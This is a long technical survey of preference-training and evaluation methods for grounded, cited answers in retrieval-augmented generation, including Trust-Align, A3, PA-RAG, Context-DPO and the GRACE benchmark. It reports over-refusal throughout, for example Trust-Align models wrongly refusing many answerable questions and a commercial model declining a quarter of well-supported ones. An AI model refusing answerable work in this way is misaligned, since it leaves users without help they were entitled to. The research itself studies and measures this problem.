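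*Long Listening Thoughts* (2026) used a model's own probabilities to compare planted and naturally occurring errors in its written reasoning about audio questions. Before DPO, the model already separated chosen answers from planted errors by 1.233 in average log-probability per token, and from its own errors by 0.900. SFT had reduced the gap between the two kinds of error from 1.743 to 0.333. APO's rejected sentences may be even less foreign to the model being trained, because it writes them itself, though under a different prompt.

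How plausible a rejected answer is seems to matter more than whether its error was planted. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) found that wrong solutions with coherent reasoning and a false fact or theorem made better rejected answers than solutions with obvious logical flaws. In *SeaPO* (2025), planting many errors in an answer helped most, but answers that were almost entirely wrong barely helped. *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026) measured how many AI judges each planted error fooled in code completion, and found that the most useful examples were those the judges disagreed on.

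*Teaching with Lies* (2025) found that planted errors worked better than a model's own mistakes for training a small Llama model to detect hallucinations. The rejected answers were either planted medical falsehoods, ranked by difficulty, or answers that a model had got wrong by itself. But detecting an error is a different task from avoiding it, and only the planted errors were carefully selected.

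None of these studies tested answers with citations, and Li and colleagues did not compare their planted errors with the model's own mistakes, which another method, Trust-Align, uses as rejected answers. In the ablation, the fabrication prompt produced the most useful pairs of the three instructed kinds. The evidence still gives reason to doubt this prompt, because sentences that ignore the passages are likely to be among the easier ones to reject.

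Later projects have tried to make constructed errors more natural. *LiteSearch-VL* (2026) has GPT-5 write wrong search steps for a small model to reject. Its rules require mistakes that such a model would really make and ban phrases that would give them away. *PA-RAG* (2024) removes some of the necessary passages from the prompt, lets the model answer normally, and uses the incomplete answers as the rejected ones.

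*SelfCite* (2025) inserts almost no artificial errors. It generates answers for 2,000 pairs of documents and questions, searches for better citations for each answer, and uses the model's original citations as the rejected version. Because the improved citations tend to be slightly longer, the method pads the originals with random nearby sentences so that the model cannot succeed just by citing more text.

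### Entailment data and A3

The Grounded Preference Model (2024) derives its preferences from entailment data, pairs of texts labelled by whether one follows from the other, so it needs no new human labels. GopherCite had made some of its comparisons from a fact-checking dataset in a similar way. The 2024 project then trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm often used in RLHF. PPO scores new answers that the model writes during training, so it does not depend on a fixed set of planted errors.

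*A3* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) generates the data for both SFT and preference training. GPT-4 wrote questions and cited answers from 31,823 groups of Wikipedia passages. When a group held a single passage, GPT-4 summarised it and then wrote a question that the summary would answer, which is easier than answering one from scratch. A verifier discarded every example with a citation F1 below 0.9, leaving 13,225 (42%). The researchers then mixed irrelevant passages into the evidence.

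Wang and colleagues used the surviving answers for SFT and again as the chosen answers for DPO. They made the rejected answers by adding, removing or swapping citations at random, or by having a model answer from irrelevant passages alone. The first three methods leave the wording unchanged. In one pair, both answers describe a 1943 naval battle in the same words, but the rejected one cites a passage about London rugby teams. Pairs like this can teach a model which passages to cite, but not which claims to leave out.

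On ASQA, Mistral-7B reached a citation recall of 84.4 and a precision of 87.0 after both stages, compared with 76.8 and 75.6 after SFT alone. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, prompted without extra training, scored 73.0 and 76.5, but it was well ahead on correctness, with 41.3 against Mistral-7B's 31.7.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the small size of their models explains the lower correctness. But size cannot explain why DPO lowered Mistral-7B's correctness on ELI5 from 8.6 to 6.0 while raising its citation recall from 37.6 to 60.7. The model had evidently learned to cite better while covering fewer of the expected claims. A3 and APO can be roughly compared on Llama 2 13B. On ASQA, the model reached a citation recall of 82.3 and a precision of 82.5 with A3, about ten and thirteen points higher than with APO, but its correctness was 31.7, nearly nine points lower.

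The same verifier filtered A3's data and scores citations on these tests, so the model might have learned that verifier's particular errors. This is less of a concern because changing the filter made little difference. After SFT, Llama 3.1 8B had a citation recall of 81.0 and a precision of 80.9 with a different verifier as the filter, compared with 81.5 and 80.6 with the original. The filter does let some poor examples through, as three students who checked 100 examples from the dataset judged the evidence sufficient in 78%.

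Harder distractors did not always help. When Wang and colleagues drew the irrelevant passages from the same narrow research field as the question, instead of the same broad field, citation recall fell from 81.5 to 77.2. This may be because some of the supposedly irrelevant passages did support the answer, so the training data marked valid citations as missing.

Wang and colleagues also trained Llama 2 7B on different amounts of data. The improvement on ASQA levelled off after about 5,000 SFT examples and 9,000 preference pairs, less than a tenth of the number in APO.

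## Trust-Align: 19,000 pairs for answering, citing and refusing

APO and A3 train a model to answer from passages and cite them. Song, Sim and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions*, also train a model to refuse when the passages do not contain an answer. Their method, Trust-Align, produces about 19,000 preference pairs, and their measure, Trust-Score, rates answers, refusals and citations together.

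### Five errors and one score

Trust-Align targets five errors, which in the Harwick case would look like this:

- Inaccurate answer. The model leaves out or misstates what it should have found, for example by giving 3 March as the reopening date.
- Over-responsiveness. The search missed the newspaper article, but the model gives a date anyway.
- Excessive refusal. The model declines to answer although passage 2 gives the date.
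- Overcitation. The model cites both passages for the date when passage 2 is enough.
- Improper citation. The model gives the right date but cites only the council notice.

Detecting these errors requires a reference answer, which Song and colleagues take from existing question-answering datasets and treat as a list of "gold claims". A question is answerable if the passages support at least one gold claim. A program first searches the passages for the wording of the claim, and a verifier called TRUE then checks whether any matching passage supports it, which rules out coincidental matches. For example, the gold answer to a question about the number of state parks in Virginia is 38. One retrieved passage contains that number, but as the length in miles of a stretch of the Appalachian Trail.

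Trust-Score is the mean of three F1 measures:

Trust-Score = (F1 for correctness + F1 for refusal + F1 for citation) / 3

Citation F1 is calculated as in the tests of APO and covers only the questions that the model answers. Refusal F1 is itself an average of two scores, one for refusing unanswerable questions and one for answering answerable ones. Correctness starts from a fraction calculated for each question:

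correctness = gold claims found in both the passages and the response / gold claims found in the passages

Suppose a question has four gold claims and the passages support two of them. The usual measure divides by all four, so a model that keeps to the passages cannot score above 50%, while a model that adds the other two from memory can score 100%. If the measure divides by the two supported claims instead, both models can score 100%, and adding unsupported claims from memory no longer raises the score. Poor search results also no longer lower the model's score. The fraction cannot show whether the model read a supported claim in the passages or remembered it, so the citation score is used to address that. Song and colleagues average the fraction once over the questions the model answered and once over the answerable ones, then combine the two averages into an F1 score.

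The refusal score depends heavily on the mix of questions. In ASQA, 64% of the test questions can be answered from the passages, compared with 30% in QAMPARI (questions whose answers are lists of names or things from Wikipedia) and 21% in ELI5. On ELI5, a model that refuses every question gets a refusal score of 44, and one that answers every question gets 17.

### From 10,000 questions to 19,000 pairs

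The seed questions come from the training sets of ASQA (3,000), QAMPARI (3,000) and ELI5 (4,000). Song and colleagues wanted questions that a model could not easily answer from memory. They grouped similar questions, had the open model Mixtral-8x7B rate how hard each group would be to answer without further information, from 1 to 7, and sampled mainly from groups rated 4 or higher. A search system fetched 100 passages per question, and they picked five that together covered the gold claims as fully as all 100 did.

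They then recombined the passages so that the same question appeared with all, some or none of the support it needed. This turned about 10,000 questions into 69,503 question–document sets. The unanswerable sets contain passages that resemble the supporting ones but support no gold claim. *GRACE* (2026), a reinforcement learning method for answering and abstaining, explains why this resemblance matters. If the passages in unanswerable cases are random, a model can identify those cases because the passages are irrelevant, and it learns little about whether evidence is sufficient.

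GPT-4 wrote the chosen answers for ASQA and ELI5. It was given the gold claims that the passages supported, so it did not have to judge the evidence. It joined the claims into prose and labelled each claim. A program then replaced the labels with citations to the smallest set of passages that covered the claims in each sentence. QAMPARI's answers are lists, so they needed no rewriting. When the passages could not answer the question, the chosen answer was a fixed apology for not finding an answer in the search results.

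The rejected answers are a model's own mistakes, unlike the planted errors in APO. Song and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the seed questions and had it respond to all 69,503 sets. It made errors in 40,985 of them, answering 13,067 unanswerable questions, refusing 8,786 answerable ones, and giving 19,132 answers with missing claims, poor citations or both.

Each faulty response received a severity score. Wrongly answering or wrongly refusing added 0.50. Missing claims could add as much as 0.40, surplus citations 0.34 and unsupported citations 0.26. The researchers ranked the responses to answerable and unanswerable questions separately and kept the worst half of each, which left about 19,000 pairs, a yield of 27% from the question–document sets. Since answers to unanswerable questions made up 32% of the faulty responses, a refusal is probably the chosen response in about a third of the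 pairs.

In an appendix, Song and colleagues test how much of this data to keep. For Llama-3-8B, training on the worst quarter of the faulty responses gave a higher Trust-Score than training on the worst half on QAMPARI (57.7 against 55.0) and ELI5, and a slightly lower one on ASQA (69.0 against 69.2). Across all nine models they trained, the smaller set scored higher in 12 of the 18 comparisons on ASQA and QAMPARI. They suggest that milder errors repeat what the model has already learned, and that training on them may cause overfitting. But the test changed both the number of pairs and their severity, so it shows that about 10,000 pairs with severe errors can work as well as 19,000, not that any 10,000 would. The researchers also still had to generate all 69,503 responses to find the worst ones.

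### What DPO added to the chosen answers

The nine models had between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters, and each was tested on three datasets, for a total of 27 settings. In 26 of them, DPO gave a higher Trust-Score than SFT on the chosen answers alone. The average gain was 2.6 points, and the largest was 6.7, for Llama-3.2-3B on ASQA. The exception was Llama-3.2-1B on ASQA, which scored two points lower after DPO and answered 42% of the questions, down from 64% after SFT.

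Most of DPO's advantage came from citations, which improved in 25 of the 27 settings. The table shows this on ASQA, alongside other systems. All except GPT-4 use Llama-3-8B.

| System | Questions answered | Correctness | Refusal | Citation | Trust-Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONT | 99.05% | 62.25 | 41.62 | 66.14 | 56.67 |
| Trust-Align without refusals | 100% | 56.54 | 39.15 | 81.39 | 59.03 |
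| SFT on chosen answers | 68.99% | 52.35 | 66.06 | 80.95 | 66.45 |
| Trust-Align | 56.43% | 53.94 | 65.49 | 88.26 | 69.23 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 86.81% | 62.96 | 61.85 | 84.35 | 69.72 |

SFT had already taught the model to refuse, and DPO slightly lowered its refusal score. GPT-4o, a larger model, also improved after SFT on the chosen answers alone, rising from 65.9 to 72.1 on ASQA and from 33.7 to 57.0 on QAMPARI.

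The training data needed examples of refusing. When Song and colleagues removed the unanswerable questions, Llama-3-8B answered everything and lost 10.2 points on ASQA. Its correctness still went up, because a model that never refuses never misses an answerable question. Instructions are a poor substitute for these examples. Without this training, Llama-3-8B answered 90% of the ASQA questions under an ordinary prompt, but only 1.5% when the prompt told it to refuse if the passages held no answer.

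Song and colleagues also compared their pipeline with one that uses GPT-4 as a critic, as some earlier projects had done. The critic is given the correct answers and supporting passages, revises a response as little as possible, and then checks the citation behind each statement. Llama-2-7B scored higher when trained on Trust-Align's pairs, by 1.3 points on ASQA, 1.8 on QAMPARI and 4.1 on ELI5. So GPT-4 was more useful for writing up claims already known to be supported than for finding and repairing faults, though the difference is small on ASQA and QAMPARI.

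### How much of the lead over FRONT comes from refusing

FRONT was the strongest baseline in most settings. Huang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models*, designed it to copy supporting quotations from the passages, then write an answer from them. ChatGPT generated the training answers, and about 8,000 remained after filtering. FRONT then applies DPO to pairs of answers that share quotations, with ChatGPT's answer as the chosen one and a smaller model's as the rejected one. On ELI5, this step raised Llama-2-7B's citation F1 from 46.2 to 56.9. Unlike in the Trust-Align appendix, citation quality kept improving as Huang and colleagues increased the data from 2,000 to 8,000 randomly chosen examples.

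FRONT was built to improve citations and does not train models to refuse. Its filter discards uninformative answers, which would remove most refusals that ChatGPT wrote. The lack of refusal training greatly lowers its Trust-Score. With Llama-3-8B, Trust-Align leads FRONT by 12.6 points on ASQA, 36.0 on QAMPARI and 17.7 on ELI5, and the refusal score accounts for 8.0, 16.0 and 15.2 of those points. Refusing also helps the other two scores, since a model that answers without evidence will usually have nothing suitable to cite.

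The version of Trust-Align trained without refusals is a fairer comparison with FRONT, because both answer almost every question. It leads by only 2.4 points on ASQA. It cites much better than FRONT (81.4 against 66.1) but covers fewer of the supported claims. As with A3, the same verifier helped build the training data and scores the citations, which may explain part of the gain.

FRONT did learn to refuse in one case. When built on Qwen-2.5-7B, it answered just 58% of the ELI5 questions and scored 46.3, against 45.0 for Trust-Align. This was the only one of the 27 settings in which a baseline beat Trust-Align.

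### Refusing too often

After Trust-Align, Llama-3-8B answered 56% of the ASQA questions, when 64% were answerable. It answered 416 of the 610 answerable questions (68.2%) and 119 of the 338 unanswerable ones, so errors in both directions partly cancel out in the overall rate. Of its 413 refusals, 194 (47%) were wrong. On QAMPARI it answered only half of the answerable questions.

GPT-4 had nearly the same Trust-Score on ASQA as the trained Llama model but behaved quite differently. It answered 96% of the answerable questions but refused only 29% of the unanswerable ones, while the Llama model refused 65%. A hospital and a general search engine would want different models, and neither could choose between these two from the Trust-Score alone.

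A model can also score well while answering very few questions. Song and colleagues tested their models on ExpertQA, a set of specialist questions that were not in the training data. In this set, 31% of the questions were answerable. Their Llama-3-8B model answered 16% of the questions and scored 54.9, just above GPT-4's 54.7. Their Llama-3.2-3B model answered 7% and still scored 49.0, well above FRONT's 40.5 on the same base model.

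Some refusals counted as correct may be unwarranted. Each ELI5 reference answer is a Reddit post reduced to at most three claims, which can lose information. One post explains that burns blister when the second layer of skin is damaged, and that blisters protect the skin underneath. Only the first point became a gold claim. If a passage explained only the protective role, the test would count a refusal as correct, even though the passage would have told a reader something useful. Models trained on data made the same way learn to refuse in such cases too.

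Song and colleagues reran the ASQA and QAMPARI tests with looser labels, which accept any textual match without the verifier's check. On ASQA, this raised the answerable share from 64% to 82% and cut the trained Llama-3-8B's lead over its untrained version with an ordinary prompt from 10.7 points to 3.1. On QAMPARI, the lead stayed above 20 points. The looser labels are worse, as the Virginia example shows, but the benefit of training depends so much on the labels that it is hard to state as one number.

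### Newer models and stricter tests

All these models date from 2023 and 2024. Some of the same researchers later tested newer ones in *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards* (Sim, Pala and colleagues, 2025). They compared ordinary versions of Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 with versions that write out their reasoning before answering. Without any further training, the reasoning versions had higher Trust-Scores in eight of nine comparisons, mainly because they were better at recognising unanswerable questions.

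Sim and colleagues then trained both reasoning and ordinary models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to a question and favours those whose rewards are above the group's average. The rewards covered correct answers, citations and refusals. Training started with 300 answerable questions and continued with 3,000 questions, half of them unanswerable. Trust-Score rose by an average of 11.5 points for reasoning models and 7.0 for ordinary ones. Refusal remained unstable in the ordinary version of Llama 3.1 8B, which went from answering 1–4% of the questions to answering all of them.

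Over-refusal also occurs outside small models trained on refusal pairs. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer in 25.9% of cases where the evidence was sufficient, compared with 21.3% for Llama-3.1-8B and 12.0% for the much larger Qwen3-235B. Claude Sonnet 4 also did notably well at abstaining when it should, so it traded some answers for caution, much as Trust-Align does.

The benefit of reasoning is less clear in a later test. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models on questions about Minecraft features that were added after the models' passages had been collected. With passages supplied, turning on reasoning made some models more likely to abstain and others less likely. Without passages, it made 8 of 13 models significantly less likely to abstain. Their answers often stated that the new feature did not exist. For example, Qwen3 32B's answer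 to a question about how much protection copper horse armour gives was that there was no such item and that it would therefore give none. Neither a model's size nor its release date predicted how often it correctly abstained.

*DeclineCraft* also lets models answer from memory, which counts as a fault under Trust-Align. When the researchers restricted models to the passages, using a prompt from another benchmark, the models declined many questions they could have answered. Refusal pairs therefore have to match the intended use. Strict refusal suits a legal assistant working from a fixed set of statutes but would make a general assistant needlessly unhelpful.

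### PA-RAG: one quality at a time

Trust-Align mixes all five errors in a single round of DPO. *PA-RAG*, published in 2025, separates the qualities it wants and trains for them in succession, after SFT on 58,858 examples. The paper gives a total of 48,700 preference pairs, although its counts for the three stages add up to 47,712:

1. Informativeness (11,788 pairs). The prompt contains up to five passages that together hold every expected answer. The chosen response includes all of the answers, and the rejected one, written with part of the evidence removed, misses some.
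2. Robustness (13,399 pairs). The prompt also contains four distracting passages, two of them on the right topic. The rejected response is one in which the model, faced with the distractors, left out an expected answer.
3. Citation quality (22,525 pairs). Both versions share the same text up to a citation. The rejected version has the model's faulty citation, and the chosen version has a correction found with the TRUE verifier.

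The results follow this division fairly closely. For Llama-2-7B on ASQA, the share of expected answers that appeared in the response rose from 38.0% after SFT to 44.0% after the first stage and 46.4% after the second, while citation F1 stayed at about 73. The third stage raised citation F1 to 77.2 and left the share of expected answers almost unchanged.

The order of the training stages matters a great deal. When the researchers skipped the first stage and trained for robustness directly, correctness fell to 25.9%. Mixing the pairs from the first two stages gave 33.7%, also worse than SFT. They attribute this to the model learning to ignore passages in general when it trains on the robustness pairs before it has learned to use good passages. Sim and colleagues likewise found that teaching a model to answer and cite before teaching it to refuse gave the best Trust-Score in most cases.

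Rejected answers also made a larger difference here than in Trust-Align. Correctness was 32.2% after SFT on the chosen answers from the first two stages and 46.4% after DPO on the full pairs. The chosen answers in the second stage are the same kind of complete response as in the first, so without the rejected answers they contain little information about which passages to disregard.

PA-RAG has no refusal pairs. Every prompt in the first two stages contains all the expected answers, and the rejected response always includes fewer of them, so the training favours fuller answers. Its tests measure correctness and citations but not refusal, so they would not reveal a model that answers when it should decline.

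## Context-DPO: training a model to follow the text over its memory

Trust-Align and PA-RAG deal mainly with passages that are incomplete or off topic. *Context-DPO* (Bi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) deals with knowledge conflicts, in which a clear and relevant passage contradicts what the model learned in training. A grounded answer follows the passage, but the researchers found that popular models often answer from memory instead. Their method uses DPO to train the models to follow the passage, with data from ConFiQA, a collection of questions about passages that the researchers deliberately made false.

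### How ConFiQA is built

ConFiQA starts from Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Kyiv, continent, Europe". A conflict is only possible if the model has memorised the real fact, so Bi and colleagues chose well-known subjects from the most visited Wikipedia pages of 2016 to 2023. Using 41 hand-picked relations, they collected 30,295 facts about 5,042 people, places and things.

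GPT-4 wrote a description of about 100 words for each subject, including the true fact. A program then replaced the object of that fact, including its aliases and other word forms, with another of the same type. For example, the edited text still says Kyiv is the capital of Ukraine but places it in South America. The researchers had GPT-4 write the true version first because a model asked to assert something false may ignore or contradict the instruction.

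There are three sets of 6,000 questions:

- Single-hop questions depend on one fact, which is changed.
- Multi-hop questions depend on a chain of two to four facts, one of which is changed. The Indian film *Gully Boy* becomes American, for example, so the currency of its country of origin becomes the US dollar.
- Multi-conflict questions also depend on a chain, but every fact in it is changed.

One multi-conflict question asks who is head of state of the country where Bobby Moore, England's World Cup-winning football captain, holds citizenship. In reality the country is the United Kingdom and the head of state is Charles III. The altered passage makes Moore an American and names Željko Komšić, a Bosnian politician, as president of the United States. A program writes both answers by filling in a fixed sentence for each relation. With the wording tidied, they are:

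- Chosen: Bobby Moore is a citizen of the United States. The head of state of the United States is Željko Komšić.
- Rejected: Bobby Moore is a citizen of the United Kingdom. The head of state of the United Kingdom is Charles III.

A model that accepted only the first change would name the real American president, so it has to follow the passage at both steps.

These pairs avoid several unintended patterns that a model can learn from preference data. The two answers have the same sentences and almost the same length, and neither has a citation or a refusal. The rejected answer is also a realistic mistake because it probably matches the model's memory, although the template wording is stilted. However, the program has removed the real names from the passage, so a model can still use the shortcut of preferring whichever names appear there.

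Bi and colleagues do not report how many pairs they used in training or describe a split between training and test questions. ConFiQA can supply at most 18,000 pairs, one per question. Data of this kind are cheap to make. In *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* (2025), GPT-4o produced 29,000 validated examples with false passages at a generation cost of $77.83.

### Results on false passages

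An answer counts as following the passage only if it gives the altered fact without denying it or adding the real one. By this measure, Llama-2-7B before Context-DPO training followed the passage on 61.5% of single-hop questions, GPT-4 on 32.6% and GPT-4o on 12.1%. Bi and colleagues suggest that larger and more refined models rely more on their memories. The strict scoring may explain part of the difference, since it fails any answer that gives the passage's claim and then corrects it.

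The table shows the percentage of answers that followed the passage. The reworded prompt presents the passage as something Bob said and asks for the answer "in Bob's opinion".

| Model | Single-hop, untrained | Single-hop, reworded prompt | Single-hop, SFT | Single-hop, DPO | Multi-conflict, untrained | Multi-conflict, reworded prompt | Multi-conflict, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 61.5 | 77.3 | 63.2 | 92.3 | 38.8 | 50.7 | 52.7 |
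| Llama-3-8B | 35.8 | 32.7 | 36.9 | 69.7 | 21.7 | 13.0 | 48.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 39.3 | 60.3 | 39.4 | 78.6 | 14.1 | 26.7 | 46.7 |
| Qwen2-7B | 24.0 | 58.0 | 24.8 | 74.3 | 10.0 | 31.0 | 54.9 |

DPO had the largest effect in every case, though on multi-conflict questions the reworded prompt brought Llama-2-7B within two points of the DPO result without any training. SFT on the chosen answers changed almost nothing. Bi and colleagues conclude that a model learns the general aim of following the passage from comparing two answers, but not from SFT.

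The training also carried over to Natural Questions, the collection of Google searches, with passages altered to support false answers. Llama-3-8B followed these passages 60.7% of the time before DPO and 98.4% after, though the reworded prompt alone raised the rate to 87.4%.

The researchers tested the models on multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, without any passage, to see whether they had lost knowledge. No score changed by more than 2.2 points, and the average change across models was below one point on each of three measures, so the models had kept most of what they knew. The test did not measure what they do with that knowledge when a passage is wrong.

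Bi and colleagues acknowledge that they focused on particular kinds of conflict and had not extensively tested the method in ordinary RAG. They still recommend this kind of training as a standard step in preparing language models.

### Retests by other researchers

Two later projects retrained models with Context-DPO to compare it with their own methods. Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*, found that Context-DPO raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy on ConFiQA from 58.2% to 72.9%. But accuracy fell from 52.0% to 37.5% on FaithEval, a multiple-choice test whose passages contradict common knowledge, and from 44.8% to 43.8% on four sets of questions with real search results, where the passages are noisy and may lack the answer. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern. Training on ConFiQA's short, formulaic answers had evidently not taught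 the models to follow passages in general.

SFT did much better in this comparison than in the original paper. Si and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on 10,000 synthetic questions of their own, and SFT alone reached 70.3% on ConFiQA, close to the 72.9% for Context-DPO. The weak SFT results in the original experiments may therefore be partly due to the data or the training settings.

The researchers used the same 10,000 questions to train their own method, CANOE, which uses reinforcement learning. Some questions come with false passages, while others come with straightforward passages, need several steps of reasoning or mix in passages about other questions. CANOE raised Llama-3-8B's average accuracy on five short-answer tests from 51.9% to 73.1%. When the researchers replaced the false passages with the same number of true ones, accuracy still reached 67.8%, which is about three-quarters of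 the full gain.

*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) divided ConFiQA into separate training and test questions. After Context-DPO, the share of single-hop answers that exactly matched the passage's answer rose from 49.0% to 76.7% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 44.0% to 52.7% for Mistral-7B, but fell slightly for Qwen3-8B, from 64.2% to 63.9%. Qwen3-8B's scores barely moved on any test, so the training may have hardly changed the model. It did have room to improve, since three other training methods raised its score above 80%.

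### The case against rewarding false text

In every ConFiQA pair, the chosen answer is false and the rejected one is true, so the method rewards a model for repeating false text that it has reason to doubt. Some passages contain signs that they were altered. One names Dan Romer as the composer of the music for *Raiders of the Lost Ark* and then praises "Williams' music", because the program replaced John Williams's full name but missed the surname. Before Context-DPO training, Llama-2-7B answered John Williams, and afterwards it answered Dan Romer. Another trained model described Charles Perrault, who wrote "Cinderella", as "known for his contributions to international crime".

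Models can be easy to mislead even without such training. In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026), adding a false statement to the prompt cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on factual questions from 79.4% to 22.4%. The reliance on memory that Bi and colleagues observed evidently depends on the facts tested and how the false claim is presented.

The argument for Context-DPO is that the user or operator chose the source. A law may have changed since the model was trained, or a company may want answers based on its own policy rather than common practice. If the model overrides the text whenever its memory differs, the operator cannot correct it by supplying a newer document. Answers from memory are also harder to check because they point to no source. On this view, the false passages are useful for training because when a passage agrees with the model's memory, a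 correct answer does not show which of the two the model used.

This defence is strongest when someone has vouched for the documents, as with an official collection of statutes. It is weaker for a search engine that fetches whatever pages match a query. In May 2024, a search engine displayed advice to put glue in pizza sauce and to eat a rock a day. Both answers were grounded in source text, the first in a joke on a forum and the second in a satirical article.

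Pushing a model to rely on the passage can also make it read the passage less well. In *FaithfulRAG*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) examined two existing approaches, one that changes the prompt and one that changes how the model selects each word. Using two sets of questions with altered passages, MuSiQue and SQuAD, they counted over-confidence errors, where the model sticks to its memory, and incorrect-match errors, where it gives up its memory but takes the wrong thing from the passage.

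| Approach | Over-confidence, MuSiQue | Incorrect match, MuSiQue | Over-confidence, SQuAD | Incorrect match, SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 13.6% | 5.2% | 16.4% | 7.1% |
| Changed prompt | 9.0% | 6.4% | 9.0% | 14.1% |
| Changed word selection | 7.3% | 14.3% | 9.0% | 16.4% |

Across both approaches and both datasets, over-confidence errors fell by an average of about 6.4 points and incorrect matches rose by about 6.7. (The paper's introduction swaps these two averages.) Neither approach trains on preference pairs, so Context-DPO may behave differently, but its drop on FaithEval in the retest fits this pattern.

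Zhang and colleagues' remedy, FaithfulRAG, needs no training. The model first lists the facts it knows about the question, and a similarity search uses them to find the most relevant parts of the passage. The model answers from these parts, judges whether the answer is reliable, and brings in more of the passage if it is not. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 69.5% to 86.3% on SQuAD and from 63.3% to 79.8% on FaithEval. The model uses its memory to find and interpret the text, but the correct answer in these tests is still the one in the altered passage, even when the model remembers a different one.

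### "Don't Pick a Winner": the same question with right, missing and wrong evidence

Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, argue against any fixed preference, whether for the passage or for memory. Their benchmark, GRACE, is unrelated to the training method of the same name. It asks each question with four versions of the evidence, a list of facts from Wikidata:

- Clean: the list contains the facts needed for the answer.
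- Missing: one of the needed facts is gone.
- Wrong: false versions, which lead to a wrong answer, replace the needed facts.
- Competing: the list contains both the true facts and the false versions.

The question and the model's memory stay the same, so any change in the score comes from the evidence. The score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and declining to answer scores zero. GRACE counts an answer as correct if it is true in the real world, so it measures truth rather than grounding. A model loses points for faithfully repeating false evidence and gains points for correctly filling a gap from memory.

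Pham Van and Tran tested thirteen existing methods on 675 questions. Context-DPO was not among them, but several other methods that favour the supplied text were. The table gives some of the results for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Astute RAG starts from the model's own knowledge, and GenRead ignores the supplied evidence.

| Method | Clean | Missing | Wrong | Competing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 70.5 | 37.3 | −63.9 | 46.5 | 22.6 |
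| FaithfulRAG | 71.4 | 37.9 | −74.1 | 49.6 | 21.2 |
| Astute RAG | 40.1 | 24.6 | −8.4 | 30.4 | 21.7 |
| GenRead | 1.2 | 1.0 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −0.2 |
| Pham Van and Tran's method | 64.3 | 44.1 | 17.9 | 55.0 | 45.3 |

None of the existing methods did well on both clean and wrong evidence. The reason is partly arithmetic. Suppose that a share π of the supplied evidence is right and the rest is wrong. A method that ignores π has an expected score of

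score = π · (score on clean evidence) + (1 − π) · (score on wrong evidence)

Each method's score is a straight line when plotted against π. When 90% of the evidence is right, FaithfulRAG scores 56.9 and Astute RAG 35.3. When half is right, FaithfulRAG scores −1.4 and Astute RAG 15.9. The lines cross at about 68%. Someone who knows π can choose the better method, and so never does worse than someone who always uses the same one.

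A large disagreement between the evidence and a model's memory shows that one of them is wrong, but not which one. AdaCAD, one of the methods tested, gives the evidence more weight as the disagreement grows. With Llama-3.1-8B and wrong evidence, AdaCAD's average weight was 0.375 when the model's memory was right and 0.367 when it was wrong, a difference within the margin of error. The extra weight made the model less accurate on 267 questions that it could answer correctly from memory. Given wrong evidence, it answered 69.7% of them incorrectly with AdaCAD and 19.9% with an ordinary prompt.

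Pham Van and Tran use Bayes' rule to set out what a decision requires. Let E be everything the system can observe. When the passage and the model's memory give different answers,

log [ P(passage right | E) / P(memory right | E) ] = log [ P(passage right) / P(memory right) ] + log [ P(E | passage right) / P(E | memory right) ]

The first term on the right is the prior, which reflects how often each source is right in such conflicts. It differs between a curated legal database and the open web, and it cannot be determined from a single passage. The second term is evidence that distinguishes the two sources. The size of the disagreement does not contribute to this term, because it is the same whichever source is wrong.

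Their method tries to supply both terms:

1. The model writes short notes on what it knows that bears on the question and the supplied facts. It does this six times, since a fact it really knows should appear more consistently than a guess.
2. A small trained network estimates how reliable each note is.
3. The model reports what the evidence says and what it knows separately, in the form "According to the provided information, X. As far as I know, Y."
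4. A second small model, the selector, estimates the probability that each candidate answer is correct. The user states π, and the system adjusts the probability of any answer taken from the evidence. It gives the best candidate if its probability exceeds one half, and otherwise declines to answer.

The adjustment in the last step is

logit(new probability) = logit(old probability) + logit(π) − logit(0.25), where logit(p) = log( p / (1 − p) )

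The 0.25 is the share of clean evidence in the selector's training data. At that setting, the system withholds an answer from the evidence if the selector gives it a probability of 0.40. If the user states that 90% of the evidence is right, that probability rises to 0.95 and the system gives the answer.

With π set to its true value, the method beat the best existing method by 25.7 points when 10% of the evidence was right and by 21.3 points when 50% was right. At 99%, the lead was 1.5 points, which is within the margin of error. This supports the defence of Context-DPO only when nearly all the documents are reliable, because following them is then close to the best policy.

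The method was less reliable outside GRACE, where its two small models were trained. On ClashEval, in which 89% of the documents contain altered information, it beat most alternatives but scored −29.1 with Llama-3.1-8B, against −9.5 for GenRead. The selector gave its answers an average probability of 49%, but only 18% were right. On questions about housing law, where the model's memory was wrong 60% of the time, the method scored 2.0 with Qwen, while the ordinary prompt scored 11.4. The method also requires the user to have a reasonable estimate of π.

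### What would make the evidence trustworthy

A person deciding whether to believe a passage might ask who published it and when, whether independent sources agree, whether it contradicts itself, and how often the publisher has been right before. In the footbridge case, the council's notice would be stronger evidence of the official closure date than a newspaper report. If one passage lacked a date, another could supply it, and a disagreement between two newspapers might reveal a misprint.

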